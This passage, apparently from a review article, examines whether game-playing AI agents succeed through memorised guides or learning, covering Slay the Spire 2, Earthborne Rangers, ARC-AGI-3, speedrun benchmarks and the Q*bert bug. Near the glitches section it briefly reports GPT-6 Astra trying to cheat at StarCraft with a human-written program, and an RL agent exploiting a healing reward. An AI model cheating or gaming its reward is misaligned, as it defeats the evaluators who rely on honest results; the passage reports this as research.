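| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.7% | 11.8% |
| Average | 25.1% | 16.9% |

A program that acted at random solved 2.7% of the bombs. GPT-5.2 solved all ten bombs of a type called Wires without the manual. In a harder variant, Complicated Wires, the models did better on average without the manual (36%) than with it (26%). Parekh and colleagues conclude that all the models used what they remembered about the game.

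Sensible guessing could explain some of these successes. The bomb explodes only after the third mistake, so if one of six wires is the right one to cut, a player who tries three different wires succeeds half the time. With fewer wires, the odds are better. The random program is a poor measure of such guessing because it also wastes moves. GPT-5.2's ten successes in a row are less likely to be luck. If every bomb had six wires, guessing would produce such a streak about once in 1,000 tries. In another puzzle, Passwords, the player turns letters until they spell a valid word. Sonnet 4.6 solved seven of ten without the manual, but knowing English well may have been enough for some of them.

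The researchers also asked multiple-choice questions about what to do in a described situation. The models answered 58.2% correctly with the manual and 22.0% without it, barely more than the 21.3% expected from guessing. Without the manual, only Gemini 3 Flash did clearly better than guessing, at 36.5%, while GPT-5.2 scored 19.6%. Parekh and colleagues suggest that seeing the puzzle helps a model remember the rule. Another possible explanation is that a player can try again after a mistake, while a multiple-choice question allows only one answer. Counting only the models' first attempts at each bomb would help distinguish these explanations.

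Gemini's results also show that recalling the manual and playing well are different abilities. It recalled the most in the written test but solved only 12.7% of the bombs when given the whole manual.

The prompt included an instruction to rely only on the information provided, but this could not stop the models from using what they remembered. Parekh and colleagues propose randomising the rules in future versions, which would make a memorised manual useless, much as Yu and Lu's altered recipes did in Minecraft. New games also avoid the problem. According to *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), agents in the ARC-AGI-3 test play unfamiliar games without being told the rules or even the goal, so the test measures discovery instead of recall.

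### What people know before they start

People who have never seen a game or its manual still know a great deal that helps them play. Dubey and colleagues' platform game took players an average of 1.8 minutes in its original form, 4.3 minutes when plain blocks replaced the objects, and 7.7 minutes when the researchers also hid the blocks among decoys. Without the decoys, players could still guess that anything that stood out was worth investigating. The researchers think this very general assumption may matter even more than knowing what keys and spikes are.

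Players also assume that things that look alike behave alike. In one version, the background resembled the platforms and ladders, but players could still learn what one platform looked like and recognise the others. They took 4.7 minutes on average. When every platform and ladder looked different, they took 7.6 minutes. Even turning the original game on its side or reversing its arrow keys slowed players down, to about 3 minutes.

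The 20-minute average for the most thoroughly disguised version may be too low, because many people gave up before finishing. Dubey and colleagues had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep players from quitting.

A reinforcement-learning agent played smaller versions of the game. Plain blocks, decoys and confusing backgrounds did not significantly affect it, but it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar objects no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional neural network, which processes similar-looking parts of an image in similar ways. So even an agent that starts by acting randomly can have a useful assumption built in.

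In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026), a model that understands images scored moments from a reinforcement-learning agent's past play to help decide which ones the agent should learn from. The researchers then changed only the pictures that the model saw, for example by drawing keys as lava. The game and the agent's own view of it stayed the same, but the agent learned more slowly and succeeded less often because the model's scores had depended on recognising the objects.

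Prior knowledge can also keep players from exploring. Dubey and colleagues gave 30 people a simple game with a robot, a princess and several hidden rewards. The players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it came across hidden rewards before reaching the princess.

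## Slay the Spire and Earthborne Rangers: new and obscure games

Researchers can make sure that a game is new to every model by writing it themselves, but such games are usually short. Commercial games last for hours, and a poor early choice may lose the game much later. A model can recall little about a commercial game that came out after the model was trained, as Slay the Spire 2 did for the models of early 2026, or that few people have written about, such as the board game Earthborne Rangers.

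Agents still start both games with useful knowledge, because Slay the Spire 2 is the sequel to a famous game and agents that play Earthborne Rangers can read its rulebook. They lack other players' advice on how to win, at least at first.

### How Slay the Spire works

In both Slay the Spire games, the player uses a deck of cards to fight through three acts with randomly generated maps. Each turn, the player draws a hand and spends limited energy to play cards from it. Winning a fight usually lets the player add a card to the deck. The player also collects relics, which have lasting effects. Each act ends with a boss, and dying at any point ends the run. Players can raise the difficulty through Ascension levels, which go up to 20 in the original and 10 in the sequel.

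No guide can give a route through these games, because the maps and the cards on offer change every time. Players also don't need a guide to learn what a card does, because its effects are printed on it. Guides mainly teach which cards work well together, what each boss will do and when to take risks. Even this knowledge may help less than it seems. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgenticSTS* that recalling text from the web is much less useful in a fight than calculating from the current state.

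### What Claude carried over from the original

*Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* describes what happened when a player who had spent more than 200 hours on the original game let Claude play the sequel on a live stream, soon after its release. The harness sent Claude the full game state as text, including a description of every effect, and let it keep notes from one run to the next.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 played four games between them as the Necrobinder, a character who is not in the original Slay the Spire, and never beat the first act's boss. The Necrobinder has a skeletal companion called Osty, who absorbs damage that gets past the player's defences. One starting card deals extra damage equal to Osty's health, so strengthening Osty helps with both attack and defence. The text included this explanation every turn, but neither model built its play around it.

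Opus 4.6 did better with the Ironclad, who appears in both games. It won the first act and got far into the second, where it met a giant sandworm, a boss that is new in the sequel. The sandworm starts a countdown and adds cards to the player's deck that delay it when played. The game only hints at what happens when the countdown reaches zero. Opus left the cards unplayed to test this, and died in four turns.

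The models also misapplied game knowledge from their training data. They kept skipping new cards to keep the deck small. That is sensible late in a run, but the starting cards are weak, and a deck without better ones soon loses.

The post attributes the difference between the two characters to the models' training data. That is plausible, but the Necrobinder may simply be harder to play. The Ironclad games also came later, after the models had written some notes, and Sonnet played only the Necrobinder games.

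### New characters for an agent that has read nothing

An agent that has never read about either game can help separate novelty from difficulty. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (Chen and Xie, 2026) trained such agents from random behaviour. The network has 6.6 million parameters and chooses each action without looking ahead. It received 1 point for a win, −0.1 for a death, and small rewards for progress and health.

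Beginners rarely reach the late boss fights where most long runs end. Later in training, about half of the episodes therefore started from saved points in earlier runs. The program chose these points more often from parts of the game where the agent was losing. Each final agent learned from roughly 1 to 1.8 billion decisions.

These are the shares of games the agents won:

| Character | In the original game? | Easiest level | Hardest level |
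|---|---|---|---|
| Ironclad | Yes | 89.8% | 15.6% |
| Defect | Yes | 83.8% | 8.1% |
| Silent | Yes | 67.6% | 2.4% |
| Regent | No | 87.1% | 12.5% |
| Necrobinder | No | 72.7% | 1.6% |

At the easiest level, these agents averaged a win rate of about 80% with both the returning characters and the new ones, as one would expect. But they won less often with the Necrobinder than with the Ironclad, so some of Claude's trouble with the Necrobinder probably came from the character's difficulty.

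The Regent, also a new character, would make a fairer comparison because the trained agents did almost as well with it as with the Ironclad. If a language model did much worse with the Regent than with the Ironclad, its knowledge of the Ironclad from the first game would be a likely reason, although a character that suits agents trained by trial and error may not suit a language model equally well.

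### AgenticSTS: supplying rules and advice

An earlier public benchmark tested five language-model configurations at the game's easiest level, and none of them won. The game's developer put the human win rate at that level at 16%. Cheng and colleagues got better results with a harness that writes a new prompt for every decision, so the prompt does not grow as the run gets longer.

The prompt can include rules from a database that covers 576 cards and 115 monsters. It can also include summaries of earlier runs and "skills", which are short pieces of strategic advice for particular situations. With neither summaries nor skills, the agent won 3 of 10 games. With skills, it won 6 of 10, whether or not it also had the summaries. If the skills had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur in more than a third of such experiments, so their benefit is uncertain.

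The skills serve as a strategy guide. People wrote one set, and the harness produced another by filling in templates. The agent won six of ten games with each set. If this result held over more games, agents might depend less on fans' guides, because a harness could produce its own.

Supplying the rules reduces the model's need to have memorised the sequel's cards, but the model still has the general strategy it learned from text about the first game. The three wins without stored advice may therefore have depended on guides to that game.

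### SpireClimb: the original and the sequel

SpireClimb, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI introduced in October 2026, tests how well models play by looking at the screen and clicking. *AlphaDefect*, a 2026 paper on a different Slay the Spire agent, mentions a 2025 agent that also used screen images and mouse actions and cleared 13 floors of the original game at the easiest level.

Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, summarises the new results as more than 90% of games won at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Both figures refer to the original game. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give separate results for the sequel:

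| Player | Original, easiest | Original, hardest | Sequel, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 17% | 35% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 20% | – |
| Top human players (estimates) | – | 85% | 95% |

Apart from Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the models won almost none of their games at the original's hardest level. Six months earlier, the leading models had struggled to win the original at all.

Epoch AI added the sequel to check whether the scores on the original came from prior knowledge. Astra's win rate was 17% in the original and 35% in the sequel, but the sequel's hardest level is easier. Top players are estimated to win 85% of games in the original and 95% in the sequel, which multiplies their odds of winning by about 3.4. The same increase in odds would have raised Astra's win rate to about 41%. The actual 35% is only slightly lower, so having less to recall seems to have hurt Astra only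 a little. This correction is rough because it relies on estimates of human win rates and assumes that the easier level helps people and models equally.

According to Chen and Xie, the models in SpireClimb could consult the game's wiki, so Astra could look up facts about the sequel that it did not remember. The result is good evidence that a model can win a game without years of memorised material about it, but weaker evidence that it can win without other players' knowledge.

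Chen and Xie's own games raise another doubt, because Astra lost all 11 when it played the sequel at its hardest level through a text interface. An agent with a 35% chance of winning each game would lose 11 in a row less than 1% of the time. Differences between the harnesses, such as the wiki, could explain part of the gap. However, Astra also lost all eight of their games with the Defect in a setting similar to SpireClimb's. Chen and Xie kept no screenshots or random seeds from those eight games, and Epoch AI's published data don't link to records of individual runs, so outsiders cannot find the cause by comparing the games.

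Eleven losses also do not show that Astra plays worse than Chen and Xie's trained agents. Those agents won 8% of games at this level on average, and a player with that win rate would lose 11 in a row about 40% of the time. A specialized program can do much better in the original game. 8e9f's *Amber Eye* describes one that won 90 of 100 games at the highest Ascension level with the Ironclad. It started with almost no knowledge of the game's mechanics, learned by playing 13.8 million games, and examines up to 262,000 positions per move. It played well without a guide, but it had far more practice than any person could get.

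### Have newer models read about the sequel?

The sequel was new to Opus 4.6 in March, but models released in the autumn may have been trained on text about it. GosuGamers' *Slay the Spire II becomes Steam's top seller* reports that more than 282,000 people were playing at once on release day, 5 March 2026. Advice spreads quickly among that many players, and by May a public database listed the cards, monsters and events.

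Astra's 35% could therefore reflect better play, guides in its training data, the wiki it could open, or all of these. A quiz like the one in *GameBoyWorlds* would show how well a model can answer questions about the sequel before it opens the wiki. Running SpireClimb without the wiki would show how much the model depends on it. The sequel is still in early access, meaning its developers sell it while they work on it. When they change a card after a model's training has ended, testers can check whether the model plays by the new text or the version it learned in training.

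### Earthborne Rangers: practice without progress

In Earthborne Rangers, the player explores a wilderness, overcomes animals and obstacles, and completes missions. Epoch AI's test, EBR-bench, covers the first five days of the story, which take an experienced player two to four hours. An agent plays this part repeatedly and can complete up to 21 objectives each time, which it has to discover. It can read the rules, look up cards, see the map and keep notes. Only its last few playthroughs count towards its score.

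Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) uses Earthborne Rangers because models are unlikely to have memorised it and because it consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision should not hold them back much. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page says the web broadly lacks useful information on how to do well at this version of the game.

In July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs, and they completed far fewer than the 20 objectives that one experienced player had reached. But Epoch AI thought the models did better than many beginners would, guessing that most beginners would complete between 0 and 8 objectives on their first attempt. The models could therefore play an obscure game to some extent without a guide.

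The main tactical problem was fatigue, which enemies and obstacles cause. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck of 24, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The experienced player lost about 0.6 cards per round this way and could play about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 and got 7.7 rounds, while random play lost 3.5 and got 5.3. These figures fit the formula

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + *f*)

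where *f* is the fatigue per round and the 1 presumably stands for a card that the player draws. Agents often rushed towards an objective without first dealing with the enemies around them, so they had only about half as many rounds in which to complete objectives.

The models also experimented too little. Players choose from four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which gives 32 basic types of deck. Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. Yet each model used the same type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some used the same type in all of them.

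### What a strategy guide added

Epoch AI also gave the models all the advice that an experienced player could think of. The models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives and remained well below the human score, which suggests that missing information was not the main obstacle. Similarly, the NetHack agents died from overeating despite a warning.

This result depended partly on how the guide was written. A later version, which recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to follow in the game, raised scores more. With step-by-step instructions, the model has to make fewer judgements about when advice applies, and the July models needed this kind of help more than they needed facts.

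How a harness handles memory could matter about as much as the first guide. When a conversation gets too long, the harness replaces older parts with a summary. This is called compaction. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or almost three objectives, when compaction happened at 250,000 tokens instead of at a much higher limit, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. The compaction limit adds no information about the game, so a model's score reflects more than what it knows or how well it learns.

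Generality Labs, an independent auditor that Epoch AI hired, found the game extremely well constructed but criticised it as a test of learning. It found that agents' notes contained contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes, and it suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

### Measuring learning in models and people

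On 27 July 2026, Epoch AI began to measure learning by comparing long runs with short ones:

learning score = *B*(10) − *B*(2)

Here *B*(*n*) is the better score from the last two of *n* playthroughs. Suppose a model completes 12 objectives after eight practice playthroughs, but 10 when it must do its best without practice. Its learning score is 2. This method is better than comparing the start and end of a single run, because a model may deliberately explore in its early playthroughs.

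Between 15 July and 15 August, 15 people also played the game under similar conditions, and 13 stayed in the study. They had ten playthroughs, a text interface and up to 60 paid hours each. They received a bonus for completing at least 10 objectives, which Epoch AI labelled "better than AI", and a larger bonus for completing 15. The best human score so far is a perfect 21.

People cannot forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI measured their learning by comparing their first two playthroughs with their last two. This may make people look like faster learners than models, although their game records showed no sign that they had treated the early playthroughs as throwaways. The participants were the researchers' contacts, and some already knew the game, so their average does not represent typical beginners.

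### GPT-6 Astra and the banned card

By September, Astra had reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, which lists that researcher's reports. The card let Astra avoid much of the game's challenge, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had used the same card, but none had worked out its full potential.

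Astra probably didn't learn this trick from a guide, because there is little about the game online. It may have discovered the trick through practice or by reading the card's text closely, and the perfect scores don't show which. If Astra did equally well in a run of only two playthroughs with the card, close reading would be the better explanation.

Epoch AI called the strategy legitimate, and the best human participant had also used it. But Epoch AI wanted to measure more than whether a model could find one trick, so on 22 September it banned the card and removed it from the reference material. Several other leading models scored about the same with and without the card, which suggests that only Astra had relied on it so heavily.

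The ban makes the comparison with humans less exact, because the human participants, including the top scorer, played while the card was still available, and newer models play without it. Even so, Epoch AI reports that leading models now do better on average than the median human participant and occasionally match the best one.

### Models begin to benefit from practice

At the end of July, the models' learning scores were close to zero or negative. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models completed two to three more. Epoch AI attributes much of this progress to better notes.

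Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5's earlier gain is an apparent exception, but Epoch AI reported it for only one setting. The title may understate how close the models are to people, because the method used to measure human learning could inflate the human result.

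Memorised strategies cannot explain most of these gains. A model that had memorised a strategy for Earthborne Rangers could use it in a two-playthrough run as well as in a longer one. Recall would therefore raise both *B*(2) and *B*(10), and most of its effect would cancel out in the learning score. A large score must come mainly from what the agent did with the extra playthroughs, such as testing decks or writing down which plans failed.

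Claude Opus 5 had already improved over five episodes of a game in Learn2Play Bench, but each episode lasted only 30 actions. In Earthborne Rangers, a model has to carry lessons across several compactions of its context within one playthrough, so its notes must include what it will need much later. The July models were poor at writing such notes.

### ARC-AGI-3: games made for the test

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, goes further than EBR-bench by giving agents no rulebook. Its designers made the games for the test, so fans could not have written walkthroughs before it came out. An agent also cannot get far by remembering which item opens which gate in a famous series.

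OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9% for the model. According to the programmer Simon Willison, that run used OpenAI's own harness and cost $19,000, while a run with the test's default harness scored 62.7% and cost $26,000. OpenAI's harness keeps the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work instead of repeating it.

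Both runs used the same model, so the 37-point gap cannot come from a difference in what the model recalled from training. The gap shows how much an agent's score can fall when it forgets what it has just worked out. An agent without a guide has to learn a game's rules by playing, and if the harness discards its reasoning, it has to learn some of them again. The lower score is still high for an agent that started without instructions.

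Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 and the later results in Earthborne Rangers suggest that language-model agents can succeed where no guides exist, although Claude's first attempts at the Necrobinder were fairly consistent with the view that they can't. It is still plausible that guides save time and that a model without them needs more exploration and better notes. Claude Fable 5's slow progress in an obscure Pokémon ROM hack fits this weaker claim.

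Models may also have practised on similar games during training. In July, Epoch AI considered it plausible that focused training could improve results on Earthborne Rangers and games like it, and the same could be true of ARC-AGI-3. A model trained this way would be more like a person who has played many puzzle games than one who has read the solution. It would still have to work out the rules of each new game, and it might do worse at games unlike those it had practised on.

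## Glitches and speedruns: tricks recalled and tricks discovered

Earthborne Rangers, where GPT-6 Astra exploited a card, has hardly any guides. Speedrunners have spent decades looking for tricks in older, more popular games, and they publish what they find, sometimes down to the exact frame on which to press a button. A language-model agent may recall one of these tricks, while an agent that has not learned from text may come across one that nobody has written down.

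### How speedrunners find and share tricks

Speedrunners compete in categories with different rules. As Cook, Charity and colleagues explain in *We Call This Controller Skip* (2025), an "Any%" run only has to reach the end of the game, while a "100%" run usually has to complete most of the optional objectives as well. Some categories forbid glitches or leaving the boundaries of a level. In a seeded category, everyone plays the same randomly generated world, so players can plan a route through it together. Speedrun.com hosts more than 5.4 million runs.

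In a tool-assisted speedrun, a person chooses the inputs in advance, often frame by frame, and software plays them back with perfect timing. This allows tricks that are too precise for a person to perform by hand. The saved file also records the exact inputs for every trick, so other players can study it and reuse parts of it.

HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues (2026) report in *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.668* that a player accidentally crashed the game in March 2025 and posted the crash on Twitter. Another player confirmed that it might allow arbitrary code execution, which means making the console run instructions the player has placed in its memory. The group's latest run with this glitch is nine frames, or about 0.15 seconds, faster than the one before.

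Other tricks take a long, deliberate search to find. *Super Mario 64 DS in 8:58.41*, by ALAKTORN and MKDasher, describes a search of about two years for ways around part of the game. At one point, they artificially moved Mario to a position he could not reach in normal play and learned that a certain glitch would let them skip a whole level, so it was worth looking for a way to perform it.

A new trick can also change the rest of the route. In BioShock, speedrunners found a skip that saved time but left the player without a skill. They then had to find new ways through later levels that had depended on that skill.

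### A worked example: the spike jump

Celeste Classic is a small platform game from 2015. The player can jump and then dash once in mid-air, and touching the floor restores the dash. Spikes kill the player, but the program applies this rule only when the player is moving towards them. Speedrunners use this to cross a row of spikes that is too wide for an ordinary jump:

1. Dash upwards from below, towards the corner of the spiked floor.
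2. Pass through the spikes from underneath and touch the floor, which restores the dash.
3. Jump off the spikes and dash across the rest.

Players who know other games will avoid the spikes in Celeste Classic, and each death on them will seem to confirm that they should. Nothing on the screen suggests that the direction of movement affects whether spikes kill. Once someone has explained the trick that uses this, it takes three steps and some practice. Fans have made a training game that teaches it.

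Cook and colleagues wrote a program that tried random inputs in a practice level for the spike jump, and it rediscovered the trick after a short series of runs. The program had no built-in assumption that spikes were dangerous, so it did not avoid them. In Dubey and colleagues' experiment with the princess, a random agent likewise found rewards that people missed. But Cook and colleagues' practice level was small, and they had chosen one that the spike jump could solve. Searching a whole game for an unknown trick is much harder, partly because nobody knows in advance what a promising attempt looks like.

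### Knowing a trick and performing it

An agent may recall a frame-perfect trick but be unable to perform it because the software it plays through accepts actions too slowly. Super Mario Bros. runs at about 60 frames per second, but a competition for Mario-playing programs let them choose an action only 25 times per second. A program limited to that rate could not have performed such a trick in the original game.

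The harness can also rule out a trick. Speedrunners of Resident Evil 7 repeatedly open the graphics menu during a run to change the frame rate. Cook and colleagues know of no game-playing agent that has had access to a game's settings.

Even an exact copy of someone's inputs may fail. Fujinuma and colleagues found that published tool-assisted runs did not always replay correctly in their software, because the runs had been recorded for a different setup. They had to adapt and check the runs first. A model that had memorised every button press would face the same problem.

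### How SpeedrunBench works

SpeedrunBench, from the company Patronus AI, tests whether language-model agents can finish games quickly, and not just whether they can finish. It covers ten games, among them Pokémon, Mario and their open-source counterparts, and has three settings:

- **Online:** the agent sees the screen and chooses the next action or a few actions, as in most of the Pokémon runs.
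- **Offline from scratch:** the agent writes a list of inputs for the whole attempt, with one input per frame. The software plays the list and reports when the agent reached the goal, or that it failed. The agent then revises the list.
- **Offline with a seed:** the agent does the same, but starts from a recording of a run that already works.

In the offline settings, the agent normally has 200 turns, gets no screenshots, and keeps its fastest run. The software carries out the agent's list of inputs exactly, so slow reactions no longer matter, and an agent that recalled a frame-perfect trick could write it into the list.

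These are the online results for reaching the first badge in Pokémon Blue:

| Player | Frames | Compared with the human record |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | About 40,435 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 4.0 times as long |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 7.0 times as long |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 11.8 times as long |

Opus 5 took about 44 minutes of game time to reach the badge, while the speedrunner took 11. Glitches don't explain the gap, because the human record comes from a glitchless run. Opus 5's whole team fainted twice, once in Viridian Forest and once in the gym, and Fujinuma and colleagues attribute much of the lost time to these defeats. The agent's knowledge of the game was enough to reach the badge, but it would have needed better battles and a more efficient route to come close to the record.

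### Pokémon and its open-source counterpart

For their matched comparison of Pokémon Blue and the lesser-known Tuxemon, Fujinuma and colleagues gave agents a working run to the first gym in each game, which the agents had to shorten:

| | Pokémon Blue | Tuxemon |
|---|---|---|
| Starting run | Claude Opus 5's online run | A scripted run of 105,400 frames |
| Best improvement | 24.4% (Kimi K3) | 5.9% (GLM 5.3) |
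| Models that never reached the goal in their own attempts | None | 4 of 11 |

The researchers infer that agents benefit from having seen Pokémon in their training data, but the starting runs were not equally good. In the Pokémon run, the whole team fainted twice, and Kimi K3 made its largest gain by avoiding one of these losses. An agent can see that losing a battle wastes time without remembering a walkthrough. If the Tuxemon script contained no such mistake, agents had less time to save in that game.

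The models also ranked differently in the two games. Kimi K3 came first in Pokémon but made no improvement in Tuxemon, while Inkling-Small came last in Pokémon and third in Tuxemon. Fujinuma and colleagues argue that a difference in difficulty would not easily explain this. However, much of Kimi K3's lead came from avoiding one defeat, so the order might change if the models tried again. The comparison would be more convincing if the starting runs contained similar amounts of wasted time and each model made several attempts.

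Agents can do well in SuperTux, a less familiar, open-source counterpart to Mario. Eight of eleven models finished its first level from scratch, in 1,844 to 2,405 frames. When they started from a slow run of 9,498 frames, no model got below 8,412. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed 1,844 frames from scratch and 9,428 when it started from the slow run. The agents made small changes to the run they received and kept its route, even though most could find a much faster one by themselves.

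A recalled walkthrough that described a safe but slow route might hold an agent back in the same way. But the three models that could not finish the level from scratch got a result only with the slow run.

SuperTux may also be more familiar to models than it seems. Few people publish speedrunning guides to it, but its source code is public and could have been in a model's training data.

### The effect of more attempts

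In the basic offline setting, an agent tests one list of inputs per turn. Fujinuma and colleagues also let some agents run up to 200 tests per turn, or up to 40,000 over 200 turns. With many tests per turn, GLM 5.2 nearly matched the human record of 37.6 seconds for the first level of Super Mario Land.

They conclude that the number of tests affects the result more than the choice of model. This is plausible, but they tried the larger test budget with only a few models. In SuperTux, those models also started from a person's recording instead of GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the extra tests were not the only change.

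A language-model agent that can run thousands of tests can work much like an agent that learns by trial and error. A wrong guess uses up only one of those tests, so the agent has less need to know the answer in advance. A fast speedrun is then weaker evidence of what the model remembered.

In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol received a 2003 tool-assisted run of the whole of Super Mario Bros. After 200 turns, it had made the run three frames faster, or about a twentieth of a second. Speedrunners have since replaced that run with faster ones, so they may already have known the improvement. Combining two other excellent runs saved 26 frames over the faster one. In both cases, the researchers supplied the published route, so the agent did not have to recall it.

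### Have language-model agents used published glitches?

Fujinuma and colleagues do not report any agent using a known glitch, though their benchmark measures times, not techniques. Clear cases of a language-model agent performing a published glitch during play are rare elsewhere too, if there are any. The closest cases involve shortcuts that the game's rules allow.

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that defeated the game's final boss, the Ender Dragon, after 27 hours. The dragon lives in a separate dimension called the End. To leave it, the agents jumped into the void and died, because a player who dies reappears in bed in the ordinary world. Human players use the same shortcut. At one point, all four agents jumped within six minutes so that the game would unload the empty End and reset the dragon, which had got stuck.

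None of the 2,783 programs the agents wrote to play the game used the web. The run does not show whether the idea came from the model's training data or from the agents' hundreds of accidental deaths, which had let them see where a dead player reappears.

It also does not show whether the agents knew any glitches, because they were told to pursue the goal and not exploit flaws in the environment. A human speedrunner has finished a randomly generated Minecraft world in under seven minutes.

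The same run suggests that the agents did not always use what the model knew. Guides to the fight explain that crystals on top of tall pillars heal the dragon. Faldor and colleagues say the model knew a great deal about Minecraft, yet an agent pointed out the crystals' role only about 21 hours into the run, nearly eight hours after the team had opened the portal to the End. The agents then destroyed all ten crystals, and the dragon died 39 minutes later. This may be another case of the knowing-doing gap, although nobody quizzed the model about the crystals.

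Faldor and colleagues also mention another project in which an agent beat the dragon on a fixed world that speedrunners use, with monsters turned off. A published route for a fixed world could include exact locations, which is impossible when the world is random.

Claude tried a similar shortcut in Pokémon and failed. *On getting unstuck* describes how Claude came to believe, wrongly, that losing its whole team might take it somewhere other than a Pokémon Center, and repeatedly let its own Pokémon faint. Deliberately losing can be a sensible way to travel, and the speedrun of Super Mario 64 DS also uses death to save time. But the player has to know where the character will reappear, as the Minecraft agents did.

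Agents have also looked for unfair advantages that don't involve glitches. *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to use a StarCraft-playing program written by a person. Models may also find new errors by reading a game's code. In *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities* (Takahashi, 2026), Fiedler urges developers to fix their security bugs because AI can now find them.

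### The Q*bert bug

The best-known trick that an agent found without any text comes from Q*bert, an arcade game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies.

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on Q*bert and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, which improves a neural network through random changes and selection. The network started with random parameters, received only images of the screen, and had to choose joystick movements. Each round of training had four steps:

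1. Make 798 copies of the network and add different random noise to the parameters of each.
2. Let each copy play one game.
3. Rank the copies by score and select the best 50.
4. Change the original network in the direction of a weighted average of their noise.

As a formula, the last step is

θ_new = θ + σ · Σ_j w_j ε_j

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, ε_j is the noise of the copy ranked *j*th, and σ sets the size of the changes. The weight *w_j* is proportional to ln(50.5) − ln(*j*), so the best copy gets about 8% of the total weight and the 50th about 0.02%. Because the weights depend only on rank, a copy that comes first with a million points has no more influence than one that comes first by ten points.

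One agent learned to kill an enemy by sacrificing itself. It waited until the enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but the points for the enemy were enough to earn a new one, so it could keep repeating the trick.

Another agent found a bug. After finishing the first level, it hopped around seemingly at random, and the cubes began to blink. The game did not advance to the next level, and the score rose to almost a million points before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why this happened.

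The agent discovered the bug but could not trigger it reliably, so discovering a trick and performing it on demand are separate abilities for this kind of agent too. The same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test games, although the games differed only in a short random delay at the start. Its mean score of about 263,000 therefore reflects neither its typical game nor its best.

Reinforcement-learning agents made a similar, though less strange, discovery in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. They learned to open a hole at one side and send the ball through it, which scores many points quickly. The best evolved agent did much the same. This is a clever tactic rather than a bug, since the game works as its developers intended. The reinforcement-learning agent that kept fighting Zubats in Pokémon Red is a different case, because it exploited the healing reward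 that its trainers had added.

### How each kind of agent can surprise its designer

The Q*bert agent did something its designers did not expect and could not explain even after watching it. They could not have prevented this by checking what people had written about the game, because the agent had not learned from any of it. An agent that learns without such writing can find an error that no player has noticed.

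Evolutionary search can find only tricks that its random changes produce and its score rewards. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most of the evolved agents dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and died when their oxygen ran out. They scored better than random play but never learned to come up for air. A trick with many exact steps and no reward until the last one, like the glitch that ends Super Mario Bros. 2, would be far harder for them to find.

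A language-model agent can draw on glitches that other people have already found, so it could surprise a designer who has never read the speedrunning forums with a trick that thousands of players know. A designer can prepare by reading the same forums and fixing the known glitches. Agents could still discover new ones, because they can also experiment, study a game's code and combine rules in unexpected ways. In the runs published so far, however, agents have forgotten facts and tried mistaken shortcuts more often than they have produced spectacular glitches.

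A direct test would use two modified copies of a famous game. In one, the experimenter would repair a well-known glitch without telling the agent. If the agent still tried the exact inputs for the glitch, it would almost certainly be recalling them, because it could not have learned them from the repaired game. In the other copy, the experimenter would add a new error after the model's training had ended, so an agent that found and used the error could not have read about it.

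## Whether the designer of an environment decides what the agent knows

An experimenter can fix a famous glitch in a game, but a language model may still have learned the trick from its training data. The experimenter has more control over what an agent learns if it starts from random behaviour, because everything it learns comes through the game. This difference matters to anyone who wants to keep certain knowledge from an agent, whether for a fair test or for safety.

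### The argument in steps

The argument that pretraining takes this control away runs as follows:

1. An agent trained from scratch learns about the world only through its observations and rewards.
2. The designer of the environment provides both.
3. A list of what the designer provides therefore limits what the agent can find out.
4. A pretrained agent also starts with information from its training text, which is not on the list.
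5. The list therefore doesn't limit what a pretrained agent knows.

Information theory gives the limit an exact form. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Let *W* be a fact about the outside world, *E* the environment with its rewards, and θ the parameters of the trained agent. If *W* can influence θ only through *E*, then

I(W; θ) ≤ I(W; E)

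The data-processing inequality implies that no amount of practice can extract information about *W* that the environment *E* doesn't contain. For an agent pretrained on text *D*, the limit rises to I(W; E, D), and *D* includes a large part of the web.

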